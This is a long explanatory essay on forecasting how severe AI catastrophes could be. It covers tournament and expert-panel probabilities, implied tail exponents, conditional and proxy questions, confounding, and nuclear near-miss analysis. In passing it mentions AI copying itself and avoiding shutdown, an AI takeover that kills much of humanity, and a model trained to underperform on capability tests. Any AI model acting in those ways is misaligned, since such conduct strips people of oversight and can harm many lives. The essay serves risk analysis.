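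The medians are also uncertain because the groups were small. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that the upper end of the 95% interval for the median forecast of total extinction risk was twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times the lower end for experts. If the AI medians are about as uncertain, the difference between 18% and 25% could easily be due to chance, but the fivefold difference for 2050 is less likely to be.

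Even within one group, forecasts of severity can vary more than forecasts of likelihood. The 16 superforecasters who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 1.82% chance, close to the 2.13% for all superforecasters. Their median for extinction was 0.088%, which implies a 5% chance of extinction given a catastrophe, compared with 18% for all superforecasters.

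### AI compared with nuclear weapons and pandemics

The superforecasters' implied severity for AI is far higher than for the other man-made risks.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance of extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
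| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

The forecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill 10% of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Someone who saw only one of these sets of forecasts would not know that the ranking reverses.

The public forecasting site Metaculus asked a similar question in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019): will an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, reduce the human population by 95% or more? The combined forecast of 241 people was 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%. At another time the site showed 65% for AI and 8% for a biological catastrophe. These percentages don't contradict the tournament's lower ones, because a 95% reduction would leave about 400 million people alive and the tournament's threshold was 5,000 survivors.

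The tournament teams' written arguments help explain why AI stands out. Several teams argued that extinction is very hard to cause because so many people live in remote places. One pointed out that 2 million people live in the Sahara, and another that a single isolated tribe could survive the worst possible bioweapon. Some thought an AI would have no reason to hunt such people down. Others replied that it might not need to, because an AI that wanted to stop metal corroding, for example, might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere and kill people everywhere. The severity of an AI catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether an AI could and would destroy something that everyone needs to live.

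### From 50 deaths to 800 million

The tournament's two thresholds are only a factor of ten apart in deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers a much wider range. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

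The experts also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Their median estimate was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and 5% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

Two points on an exceedance curve are enough to calculate an implied tail exponent, if we assume that the curve is a power law between them. For slow progress it is

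α = log₁₀(62% ÷ 1%) ÷ log₁₀(800 million ÷ 50) = 1.79 ÷ 7.20 ≈ 0.25.

For rapid progress, the exponent is about 0.15. With these exponents, making the harm ten times larger divides its probability by only 1.8, or by 1.4 for rapid progress. The probability would be divided by 3.4 with the exponent of 0.53 that Clauset measured for wars between states, and by 4.2 with Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62 for epidemics. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports results equivalent to exponents of about 0.5 to 0.8 for wars, earthquakes, storms, wildfires and accidents, and 0.48 for all disasters together.

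If AI harms had the same exponent as wars, a 62% chance of at least 50 deaths would imply roughly a 0.01% chance of at least 800 million. The panel's 1% and 5% are about 100 and 500 times as high.

There are several problems with the calculation, but correcting them doesn't bring the exponents near 0.48:

- The measured exponents describe single events, whereas the panel forecast the chance of at least one event by 2050. If events occur independently, a 62% chance of at least one means that we should expect about 0.97 of them. Using expected numbers of events raises the exponents to 0.28 and 0.18.
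- The 62% includes events that cause $100 billion in damage and kill nobody. If half of it comes from such events, the chance of 50 deaths is 31% and the exponents fall to 0.21 and 0.11.
- The 62% covers all rates of AI progress, but the 1% and 5% each assume one. Even if rapid progress made the smaller harm certain, the exponent for rapid progress would be only 0.18.

The panel's two thresholds also differ by a factor of 16 million, a far wider range than the historical data cover. In the records that Clauset and colleagues used, the Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, about 2,100 times as many as the median war between states. Nobody has measured a single exponent over a range as wide as the panel's for any harm.

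### Inconsistent, or a different kind of harm

The flat curve might mean that the experts' forecasts are inconsistent. People may fail to lower their probabilities enough as the harm gets larger, particularly if they answer in percentages rather than odds. With an exponent of 0.25, a harm that kills at least 50 people has an 18% chance of killing more than 50,000, and with 0.15 the chance is 35%. Both seem much too high for the kinds of event the panel mostly expected, AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Many of the experts might reject those numbers if they saw them.

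But the experts could be consistent if they believe that an AI catastrophe would happen through a different mechanism from smaller accidents, such as a system taking control of weapons or factories rather than hospital software failing. Someone could expect ordinary AI accidents to become rarer with size about as quickly as wars do, and separately give a 1% or 5% chance to an AI takeover that kills a large part of humanity. Their exceedance curve would fall steeply at first and then become almost flat, so an exponent calculated from its two ends would not describe either kind of harm.

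The slope also depends on how people respond to the first disasters. Some panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. If they are right, smaller harms would make the largest ones less likely, and the curve should be steeper.

A forecast for a harm of intermediate size would help distinguish these explanations. If the exponent is the same throughout, the chance of more than 1 million deaths by 2050 is about 5% with slow progress and 14% with rapid progress. If ordinary harms follow the exponent for wars and a takeover is a separate risk, the chances are about 1.3% and 5.3%.

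Samotsvety's combined forecast was a 10% chance that AI would cause more than 1 million deaths in a single year within ten years. That is closer to what a constant exponent would give, but it is weak evidence because the six answers ranged from 1% to 40% and came from different people two years earlier. At least one forecaster also counted wars fought with AI. If AI makes wars more likely or deadlier, many of its harms could be at least as large as a war, and the curve could be flat up to a million deaths without either a takeover or a mistake.

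It would be better to ask the same people about 1,000, 100,000, 10 million and 800 million deaths, all under the same scenario, and calculate each person's curve. The institute has done this kind of calculation for causes. It divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, and the median share by 2100 was 67% with rapid progress. Dividing the two medians, 10% and 15%, also gives 67%, but the two methods could give different results for death tolls.

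### A million deaths or 800 million

The panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study, gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm by 2030. The tournament's experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance, and its superforecasters gave it 0.01%. These forecasts may not contradict each other, because the study attributes at least part of the gap to its lower threshold of 1 million deaths, compared with the tournament's 800 million.

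Tail exponents can be used to estimate how much of the gap between the forecasts could come from their different thresholds. If the exponent is 0.62, as for epidemics, raising the threshold 800-fold divides the probability by about 63. That would lower 21.5% to 0.34%, almost exactly the tournament experts' forecast. Reaching the superforecasters' 0.01% would take an exponent of about 1.15, a much thinner tail than that of wars or epidemics. The two expert panels may therefore disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers, while the superforecasters probably thought AI harms less likely at every size.

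The close match with the experts is partly luck. The Delphi panel's 21.5% also covers losses of $100 billion and harms such as global democratic collapse, so its probability of more than 1 million deaths must be lower. The 21.5% is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, whereas the tournament figures are medians. The panel also answered three years after the tournament, when AI was far more capable.

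The Delphi study is harder to compare with LEAP. The median LEAP expert thought that a harm of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion, if it occurred, had a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives about 16%. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to harm of at least 1 million deaths or $100 billion, by an earlier date and from only one of 24 risks. One person could hold both views only if much of the 21.5% came from harms that LEAP didn't count, such as political collapse or losses that build up over many small events. The difference between averages and medians might also explain the gap. Otherwise, the two panels disagree about how dangerous the next few years will be.

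### Consistent and wrong

At least one forecast in an inconsistent set must be wrong, but forecasts can all be wrong and still be consistent. If we divided all the superforecasters' AI probabilities by 100, they would still be lower for larger harms and higher for later dates, and the implied chance of extinction given a catastrophe by 2100 would still be 18%. We therefore can't use consistency checks to determine whether the original or the reduced probabilities are closer to the truth.

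The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, but AI reached that level in July 2025. If they also underestimated how soon AI could kill everyone, their 4% chance of extinction given a catastrophe by 2050 would be too low, even though it is consistent with their other forecasts.

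## Conditional forecasts and nearer questions

Only outcomes can show whether consistent forecasts are also right, and no AI harm has yet been nearly as severe as those that worry people most. Forecasters can still get some feedback by making a severity forecast conditional on something that may happen soon, or by forecasting something smaller that resolves sooner.

### Severity under a condition

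A conditional severity question might read, "If an AI-enabled attack makes at least 20 hospitals turn ambulances away on the same day before the end of 2028, how many excess deaths will follow within 12 months?" The forecaster answers with exceedance probabilities or quantiles. If the attack happens, a panel counts the deaths and the organiser scores the answer. If 2028 ends without one, the question is void and nobody gets a score.

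The condition has to be defined as precisely as the harm, so that a panel can check it within days. If the panel were still arguing about whether the condition was met when the death toll became known, the toll might influence whether it scores anyone.

Voiding a conditional question when its condition isn't met keeps the scoring proper, but leaves most of the forecasters' work unscored. If the condition has a 2% chance of being met each year, a question asked annually resolves about once in 50 years. A $1,000 prize for the best answer, paid only if the question resolves, is then worth $20 on average, which won't pay for much research. An organiser could ask 50 such questions about different industries and countries and expect an average of one to resolve each year, though several might resolve in one bad year and then none for a long time.

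Forecasters also need to consider how the condition would come true. An attack on 20 hospitals is more likely if AI systems have become much better at hacking by 2028. Someone who pictures the attack happening with today's AI will probably predict too few deaths. Forecasters should average over all the ways the attack could come about, weighted by how likely each is. That average is right for a severity forecast, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would do.

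### Why a mask mandate can look deadly

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government mandates masks for at least three months, and how many will die if it doesn't. The difference between the two answers can reflect more than the effect of the mandate, because a government is more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could therefore correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

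Suppose masks cut deaths by 20% whatever happens, and the forecaster believes the following.

| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this wave | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government mandates masks | 90% | 10% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 400,000 | 80,000 |

If there is a mandate, the wave has a 90% chance of being severe, so the forecaster expects 0.9 × 400,000 + 0.1 × 80,000 = 368,000 deaths. If there is no mandate, the expected number is 0.1 × 500,000 + 0.9 × 100,000 = 140,000. The mandate appears to cause 228,000 extra deaths, although it would prevent 60,000 on average.

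Both conditional forecasts are correct, but the difference between them is misleading because the size of the wave affects both the government's decision and the number of deaths. Statisticians call this confounding. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares it to vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner and richer and smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself may reduce the risk of death a little.

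Forecasts about AI policy have the same problem. Governments are more likely to restrict AI models after serious incidents, so a forecaster might expect more deaths in a world with restrictions even if every restriction helps. The problem also affects the LEAP survey, in which experts gave a higher risk of catastrophe under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says its scenarios only "partially" identify the risk that rapid progress adds. A world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or more rivalry between states, and some of the extra risk would come from those differences.

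### Deciding by lottery

Much of the debate about confounded forecasts concerns futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that governments use conditional prediction markets to choose policies. Traders bet on what will happen under each policy, and the organisers cancel the bets on any policy the government doesn't adopt. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a case where Kim Jong-Un's hold on power affects both who wins an American election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. The market then shows a link between the winner and the attack even though neither causes the other.

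Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the problem goes away if the prices are conditional on random decisions. If a coin toss decides whether to mandate masks, the wave is just as likely to be severe with a mandate as without one. The forecaster would then predict 240,000 deaths with a mandate and 300,000 without, and the difference is the mandate's true effect.

A government could pick just 5% of its decisions at random, settle those by lottery, and score only the forecasts about them. Forecasters would do best to answer as if the lottery would decide, and the government could use their answers to make the other 95% of decisions.

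This works well when there are many small decisions, such as which hospitals get a new security system first. It is much harder to imagine a government tossing a coin over whether to allow a powerful AI model, and nobody can randomise the speed of AI progress. The lottery also makes outcomes scarcer. If 2% of decisions lead to a harm above the threshold, only one decision in 1,000 will both go to the lottery and lead to such a harm.

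Karger and colleagues suggest instead asking forecasters to predict deaths in the world as it is, and then to predict deaths assuming the mandate takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. Forecasters then don't have to think about what would have led the government to act. The mandate is immediate because one that started in a year could arrive in many different states of the pandemic, and forecasters would have to consider each one. The first forecast also allows for a later mandate, so Karger and colleagues mention a stricter version with a third question that assumes no immediate mandate.

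No outcome can settle these questions, because nobody can observe the same country at the same time with and without a mandate. Karger and colleagues therefore scored their forecasters against one another.

### What a nearer question is worth

A proxy question resolves sooner or more often than the harm of interest, and its answer is evidence about that harm. Thousands of questions about AI resolve within a few years, but most would be poor proxies. Forecasters can compare them by value of information, which is how much they expect a question's answer to improve their forecast of the harm.

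Forecaster A, from the earlier example, gave an attack that kills more than 50 people a 10% chance of killing more than 500. As a proxy, A might use whether an AI-enabled attack will disrupt at least 20 hospitals on the same day before the end of 2028, and give that a 20% chance. If it happened, A would raise the 10% to 30%, because it would show that these attacks can spread. If it didn't, A would have to lower the 10% to 5%, because the two possible new forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to the current one: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If the average were higher or lower, A would already expect to change the forecast in that direction and should do so now.

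McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, calculate the value of information as

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U)),

where U is the harm of interest and c is a "yes" to the proxy question. The function D measures how far the forecast moves from p to q:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the average improvement in the logarithmic score from forecasting q instead of p, if q is right. For A, the proxy's value is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.044. The most any question could be worth to A is 0.325, the value of learning whether U is true, so the proxy is worth about 14% of the maximum. Two other proxies would be worth much less.

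| Proxy | Chance of yes | A's forecast if yes | A's forecast if no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack disrupts 20 hospitals on one day | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| An attack closes every hospital in a country for a week | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| AI companies' revenue doubles | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.2% |

The closure of every hospital would change A's mind most, but it almost certainly won't happen, and A would learn almost nothing if it didn't. Either answer to the revenue question is plausible, but A doesn't think revenue has much to do with the size of an attack.

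All these values depend on A's own beliefs. If A is wrong about what a 20-hospital attack implies, the proxy will move A's forecast far in the wrong direction, and the calculated value will still be 14%.

### Questions from interviews

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test whether interviews with experts produce better questions than the ones people already forecast. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot.

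The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution rules. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each of a much smaller set. They also rated some of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and on Manifold, another public forecasting site.

In some of the superforecasters' ratings, questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones for questions resolving in 2030 (p = 0.025). The ratio was 11 for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but the difference between interview and popular questions wasn't statistically significant.

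| Question | Source | Average chance of yes | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over 1 million people unintentionally, and experts think the response has not reduced the risk | Interviews | 6% | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | Interviews | 16% | 3.6% |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | Interviews | 39% | 1.4% |
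| Before 2030, an AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Metaculus and Manifold | 43% | 0.3% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own | Interviews | 35% | 0.02% |

The ninefold advantage is fragile. For the question about voting, travel and money, one superforecaster's answers gave a value of 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That superforecaster thought the event had only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that rating, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall by about a third. The comparison also favoured the interviews, because most of their questions had passed a screening for informativeness, whereas the researchers picked the other questions mainly for popularity.

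Even so, asking people what would change their minds plausibly produces more informative questions than counting how many people find a question interesting. But the most informative question in the table might not resolve until 2050, and it is nearly as hard to learn from as extinction itself because it requires more than 1 million deaths.

The study also measured information about the likelihood of extinction, not severity. To find proxies for severity, researchers would have to ask how each answer would change a forecast such as A's, which assumes a harm has passed the threshold.

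Confounding also affects these forecasts. In the experts' answers, extinction was more than twice as likely after one of these warning events as without it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because a warning might frighten governments and companies into reducing the risk. The event is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also cause people to make AI safer, and a conditional forecast combines both effects in one number. The question about 1 million deaths partly separates them by requiring that the response has not reduced the risk.

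### A gap that is hard to close

A proxy can also help people who disagree, if they can find a question whose answer would bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

The project's 22 participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's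 arguments.

The sceptics and the concerned group looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations more than theoretical arguments. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress passed without such a finding.

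The result is less surprising given that nobody can expect to change their mind in a particular direction. A question can therefore be expected to narrow a gap only if the two sides also disagree about its answer. If both sides assigned the same probability to METR's finding, the gap after learning the answer, averaged over the possible answers, would be at least as large as before. The institute similarly argues that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

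Much of this disagreement also concerned dates well after 2030. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of AI doing severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years: 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

Even several answers together might not close the gap between superforecasters and concerned experts. In a later survey for the conditional trees study, seven superforecasters considered combinations of four of their most informative questions. If all four turned out badly, the superforecasters would multiply their average probability of extinction, 0.94%, by 10.7, to about 10%. That is still below the 16.8% that the study's concerned experts gave before any of the questions had resolved.

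### Cybercrime losses as a proxy

The losses that victims report to the FBI can serve as a proxy that resolves every year in dollars. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of $20.877 billion for 2025, up 26% from 2024 and about double the total for 2022. The LEAP survey included a forecasting question on this total under slow and rapid AI progress through 2030.

| Median expert forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
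|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Under rapid progress, the experts also gave a one in four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031.

The FBI will probably publish the first outcome, its total for 2026, in spring 2027. But nobody will know then which row to score, because the condition concerns AI progress through 2030. If progress is somewhere between slow and rapid, both rows are void. An unconditional forecast of the same total would give feedback each year.

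Both medians for 2031 are below the roughly $86 billion that losses would reach if they kept growing as fast as they did from 2022 to 2025. A total close to $70 billion would therefore show that the experts had some skill, because they would have been right to expect growth to slow.

It would show much less about whether they can predict a cyberattack that costs $100 billion. The FBI's total is the sum of losses from about a million complaints, which average $20,699 each. Fraud makes up almost 85% of the total, and investment scams alone cost victims $8.6 billion. Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until they pay, accounts for only $32 million. The FBI warns that this figure is too low, because some victims report no amount and the figure usually leaves out lost business, wages and repairs. Those losses would make up most of the cost of a very large attack.

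If reported ransomware losses rose a hundredfold, the total would rise by only 15%, which is less than it rose last year. A forecaster could therefore predict the total accurately for a decade and still miss a change in ransomware. An attack on the scale that Henderson and colleagues expect once in about 200 years could also add little to the total, if most of its cost came from interrupted business.

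A large miss might be more informative. Suppose losses reached $150 billion in 2031. Many LEAP respondents expected AI to increase losses through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. The same methods can trick an employee into giving an attacker access to a company's network, so forecasters should probably raise their estimates of how often serious attacks begin. They would still have learned little about how far an attack spreads, which mostly determines its severity.

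The FBI also counts losses reported in complaints that mention AI, which came to $893 million in 2025. This figure seems closer to what AI forecasters care about, but it depends on victims realising that AI was involved, and many probably couldn't tell.

### Accurate about 2025, divided about 2100

A proxy could also show whose judgement to trust. If people who forecast the next few years well also tended to agree about the long-run risks, that would be a reason to take their long-run estimates seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks this for the 2022 tournament, using the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

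The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about these risks than the least accurate.

On the resolved tournament questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical accuracy. Both groups underestimated progress on four AI benchmarks, but superforecasters underestimated it more, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. These results weaken a common argument for trusting superforecasters about catastrophes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred their estimates to those of domain experts, partly because of what it called "scant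 evidence" about the two groups' track records. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that superforecasters' skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

Good short-run forecasters might still be better long-run forecasters on average, even though they disagree with one another now. The institute compared short-run accuracy with people's beliefs about 2100, because nobody yet knows how accurate those beliefs are. The comparison therefore doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasts.

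The test also couldn't have detected a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be distinguishable from zero, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.15. The participants were also similar in skill. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, whereas members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

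Many of the questions were also poor tests of skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The AI questions were harder, but the four benchmark results probably all came from the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they provide less evidence of skill than four independent outcomes would.

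The results are even less informative about severity. The resolved questions covered topics such as AI benchmarks, the cost of green hydrogen, and carbon capture, and a forecaster can be good at those without knowing how large a disaster would become. The questions that resolve in 2030 are somewhat more relevant. On one of them, both groups predicted that the world will have declared about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. But this question only tests how well forecasters predict the number of emergencies that reach that threshold, not how many people each one kills.

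### Testing a proxy

Because the evidence for transfer is weak, a forecaster should have to justify each proxy. The most important test is whether the proxy and the large harm share a mechanism. The hospital question meets this test fairly well, because an attack would have to spread between networks both to disrupt 20 hospitals and to kill thousands of people. The FBI total is a poor proxy for catastrophic attacks, because investment scams could double without making any attack spread further.

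A proxy should also cover a wide range of sizes, including some close to the harm of interest. An organiser could ask whether the largest attack of the year will disrupt more than 5, 20, 100 or 500 hospitals. The answers over several years would show how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger, which a total would not show. They would support a forecast about 1,000 hospitals much better than one about a million deaths, because a million deaths might require a different mechanism.

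People could also change the proxy without changing the risk. An AI developer that wanted to avoid regulation could train a model to do badly on a test for dangerous capabilities. Reported fraud might fall because banks quietly refund their customers, or rise because the FBI advertises its website for reporting it. It is harder to hide 20 hospitals turning ambulances away, although officials could still dispute whether the attackers used AI. Organisers can reduce the problem by using several measures from independent sources and letting outsiders run the tests.

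Finally, before the proxy resolves, the forecaster should publish the new forecast they would give after each possible answer. Otherwise they can decide how much the result matters after seeing whether it supports their view. The survey software in the conditional trees study asked people to revise their answers if their probability of extinction was lower than their probability of a "yes" multiplied by their probability of extinction given a "yes". McCaslin and colleagues also suggest checking, once the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update their forecasts as they expected to.

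Forecaster A has stated such a link, so if 2028 ends without an attack on 20 hospitals, A's probability that an attack with more than 50 deaths will have more than 500 should fall from 10% to 5%. If A still gives 10%, A should be able to name the other evidence that kept it from falling.

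## Using near misses as evidence

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or chance. Near misses can be good proxies for the harm because they begin the same way and happen far more often. Nuclear regulators have spent more than 40 years using them to estimate probabilities, and catastrophe modellers have a separate method for estimating how large the harm could have been.

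### From an event report to a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event that brings a reactor closer to core damage, and the programme estimates how close.

The law requires plant operators to report any event in which a safety function fails or degrades. A contractor compares each report with a list of warning signs, such as the loss of outside electricity, and discards about 85% of the reports (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). In 2024, plants filed 165 reports and the contractor kept 24. NRC analysts classed nine of those as precursors (Hunter, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, 2025). A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a generator failure that the plant had not reported.

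The analyst then places the event in an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and splits at each safeguard into one branch where the safeguard works and one where it fails. Every path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its branches, each estimated given what has already happened on that path.

Next, the analyst changes the tree to match the event. Anything that failed gets a failure probability of 1. Safeguards that worked generally keep their ordinary failure probabilities, because a generator that started on the day of the event might not have started on another day. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have damaged the core given what failed.

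Sometimes workers at a nuclear plant find that a safeguard was broken but wasn't needed during that time. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted, counting at most one year of the fault.

An event is a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000. (Some plants have a higher minimum for events that shut a reactor down.) The latest significant precursor on the 2024 list dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a badly degraded reactor vessel head and several other faults. The NRC's result for that event was 6 in 1,000.

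### A storm in Iowa

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, and the reactor shut down. Both emergency diesel generators started. Debris later clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of them, but operators opened a bypass and the generator kept running. Outside power returned after about 25 hours.

Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, set the probability of losing outside power to 1, treated the strainer as clogged and assumed that outside power could not return within 12 hours. Hunter left the generators' chances of failing at their ordinary values. The result was 8 in 10,000. The largest contribution, about 35% of the total, came from a path in which both generators and two high-pressure cooling systems failed and operators could not restore power within 30 minutes.

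Hunter gives a 90% uncertainty range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, but this range covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the model. The choice of what to include in the model matters more. The plant had portable generators and pumps for emergencies, and without them the probability would have been almost 1 in 100, far outside the range. There was little data on this equipment's reliability. Early figures suggested that it fails 2 to 10 times as often as permanently installed equipment, and Hunter assumed 3 times as often.

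The NRC first estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000, according to its *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*. That was high enough to make the storm a significant precursor, which the NRC has to report to Congress. Analysts revised the estimate after comments from the plant and an industry group, partly because the first version did not account for the possibility of restoring outside power within 24 hours. The correction seems fair, since operators probably could have restored power after about 23 hours. But it also shows that a near miss can change category without any change in what happened.

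### Adding up the events

If the conditional probabilities are right, their sum is the number of core-damage accidents that we should have expected from those events. The NRC divides each year's sum by the number of years of reactor operation to get an index of risk, a method that Hunter (2021), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report*, describes. The seven precursors of 2020 add up to about 9 in 10,000. The United States had about 95 reactors operating that year, so this is roughly 1 in 100,000 per reactor. (The official index also counts a long-lasting fault in every year that it existed.)

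The Duane Arnold storm accounts for about 90% of the 2020 total, and two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 made up about 65% of the total risk for that period. As with any heavy-tailed harm, missing one bad event could change the average a lot.

Changes in method also make the totals hard to compare over time. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the programme's first study found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and estimated about one severe core-damage accident per 430 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was about one per 6,000 reactor-years. Sattison credits safety improvements after Three Mile Island for the lower risk, but warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports because analysts kept changing how they selected and modelled events.

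### How far the harm would have spread

Precursor analysis mainly informs forecasts of likelihood. The calculation stops at the threshold of core damage and doesn't estimate how much radioactive material would escape or how many people would be exposed.

The Iowa storm, for example, tore a small hole in the wall of the reactor building, which is meant to contain any radioactive release. In a later test, the building held a vacuum of 0.24 inches of water, just short of the required 0.25. The plant's operator concluded that the building would still have done its job. A much larger hole could have made the consequences of core damage far worse, but the estimated chance of core damage would still have been 8 in 10,000.

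To estimate severity, the analyst must therefore also ask how far the harm would have spread if the last safeguard had failed. One method is downward counterfactual analysis, which considers how past events could have gone worse. Gordon Woo, of the catastrophe modelling company RMS, developed it for insurers. In *Reimagining history* (2017), a report written with RMS, Lloyd's notes that people more naturally think of upward counterfactuals, in which events go better, such as "if only the student had studied harder". Few people ask how much worse a lucky escape could have been.

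In July 2017 an Air Canada flight approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four full planes were waiting. It was 30 metres above the ground when air traffic control ordered the pilot to abort. If the pilot had pulled up five seconds later, the plane would have hit the third of the four. Investigators can learn about severity as well as likelihood from this near miss, because they know how many planes were on the taxiway and roughly how many people were on board.

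The method also works for events that did cause harm. Most of the radioactive material released at Fukushima in 2011 blew out to sea. RMS looked at wind records for the area and found a significant chance that the material would have blown inland instead.

Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, turns such stories into numbers by giving each past event a table of possible losses, each with a probability. Suppose the record covers N years. An analyst can estimate the annual rate of losses above any size x as

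(sum of the probabilities of all outcomes with losses above x, over all events) ÷ N.

Repeating this for different values of x gives an exceedance curve that includes disasters that nearly happened.

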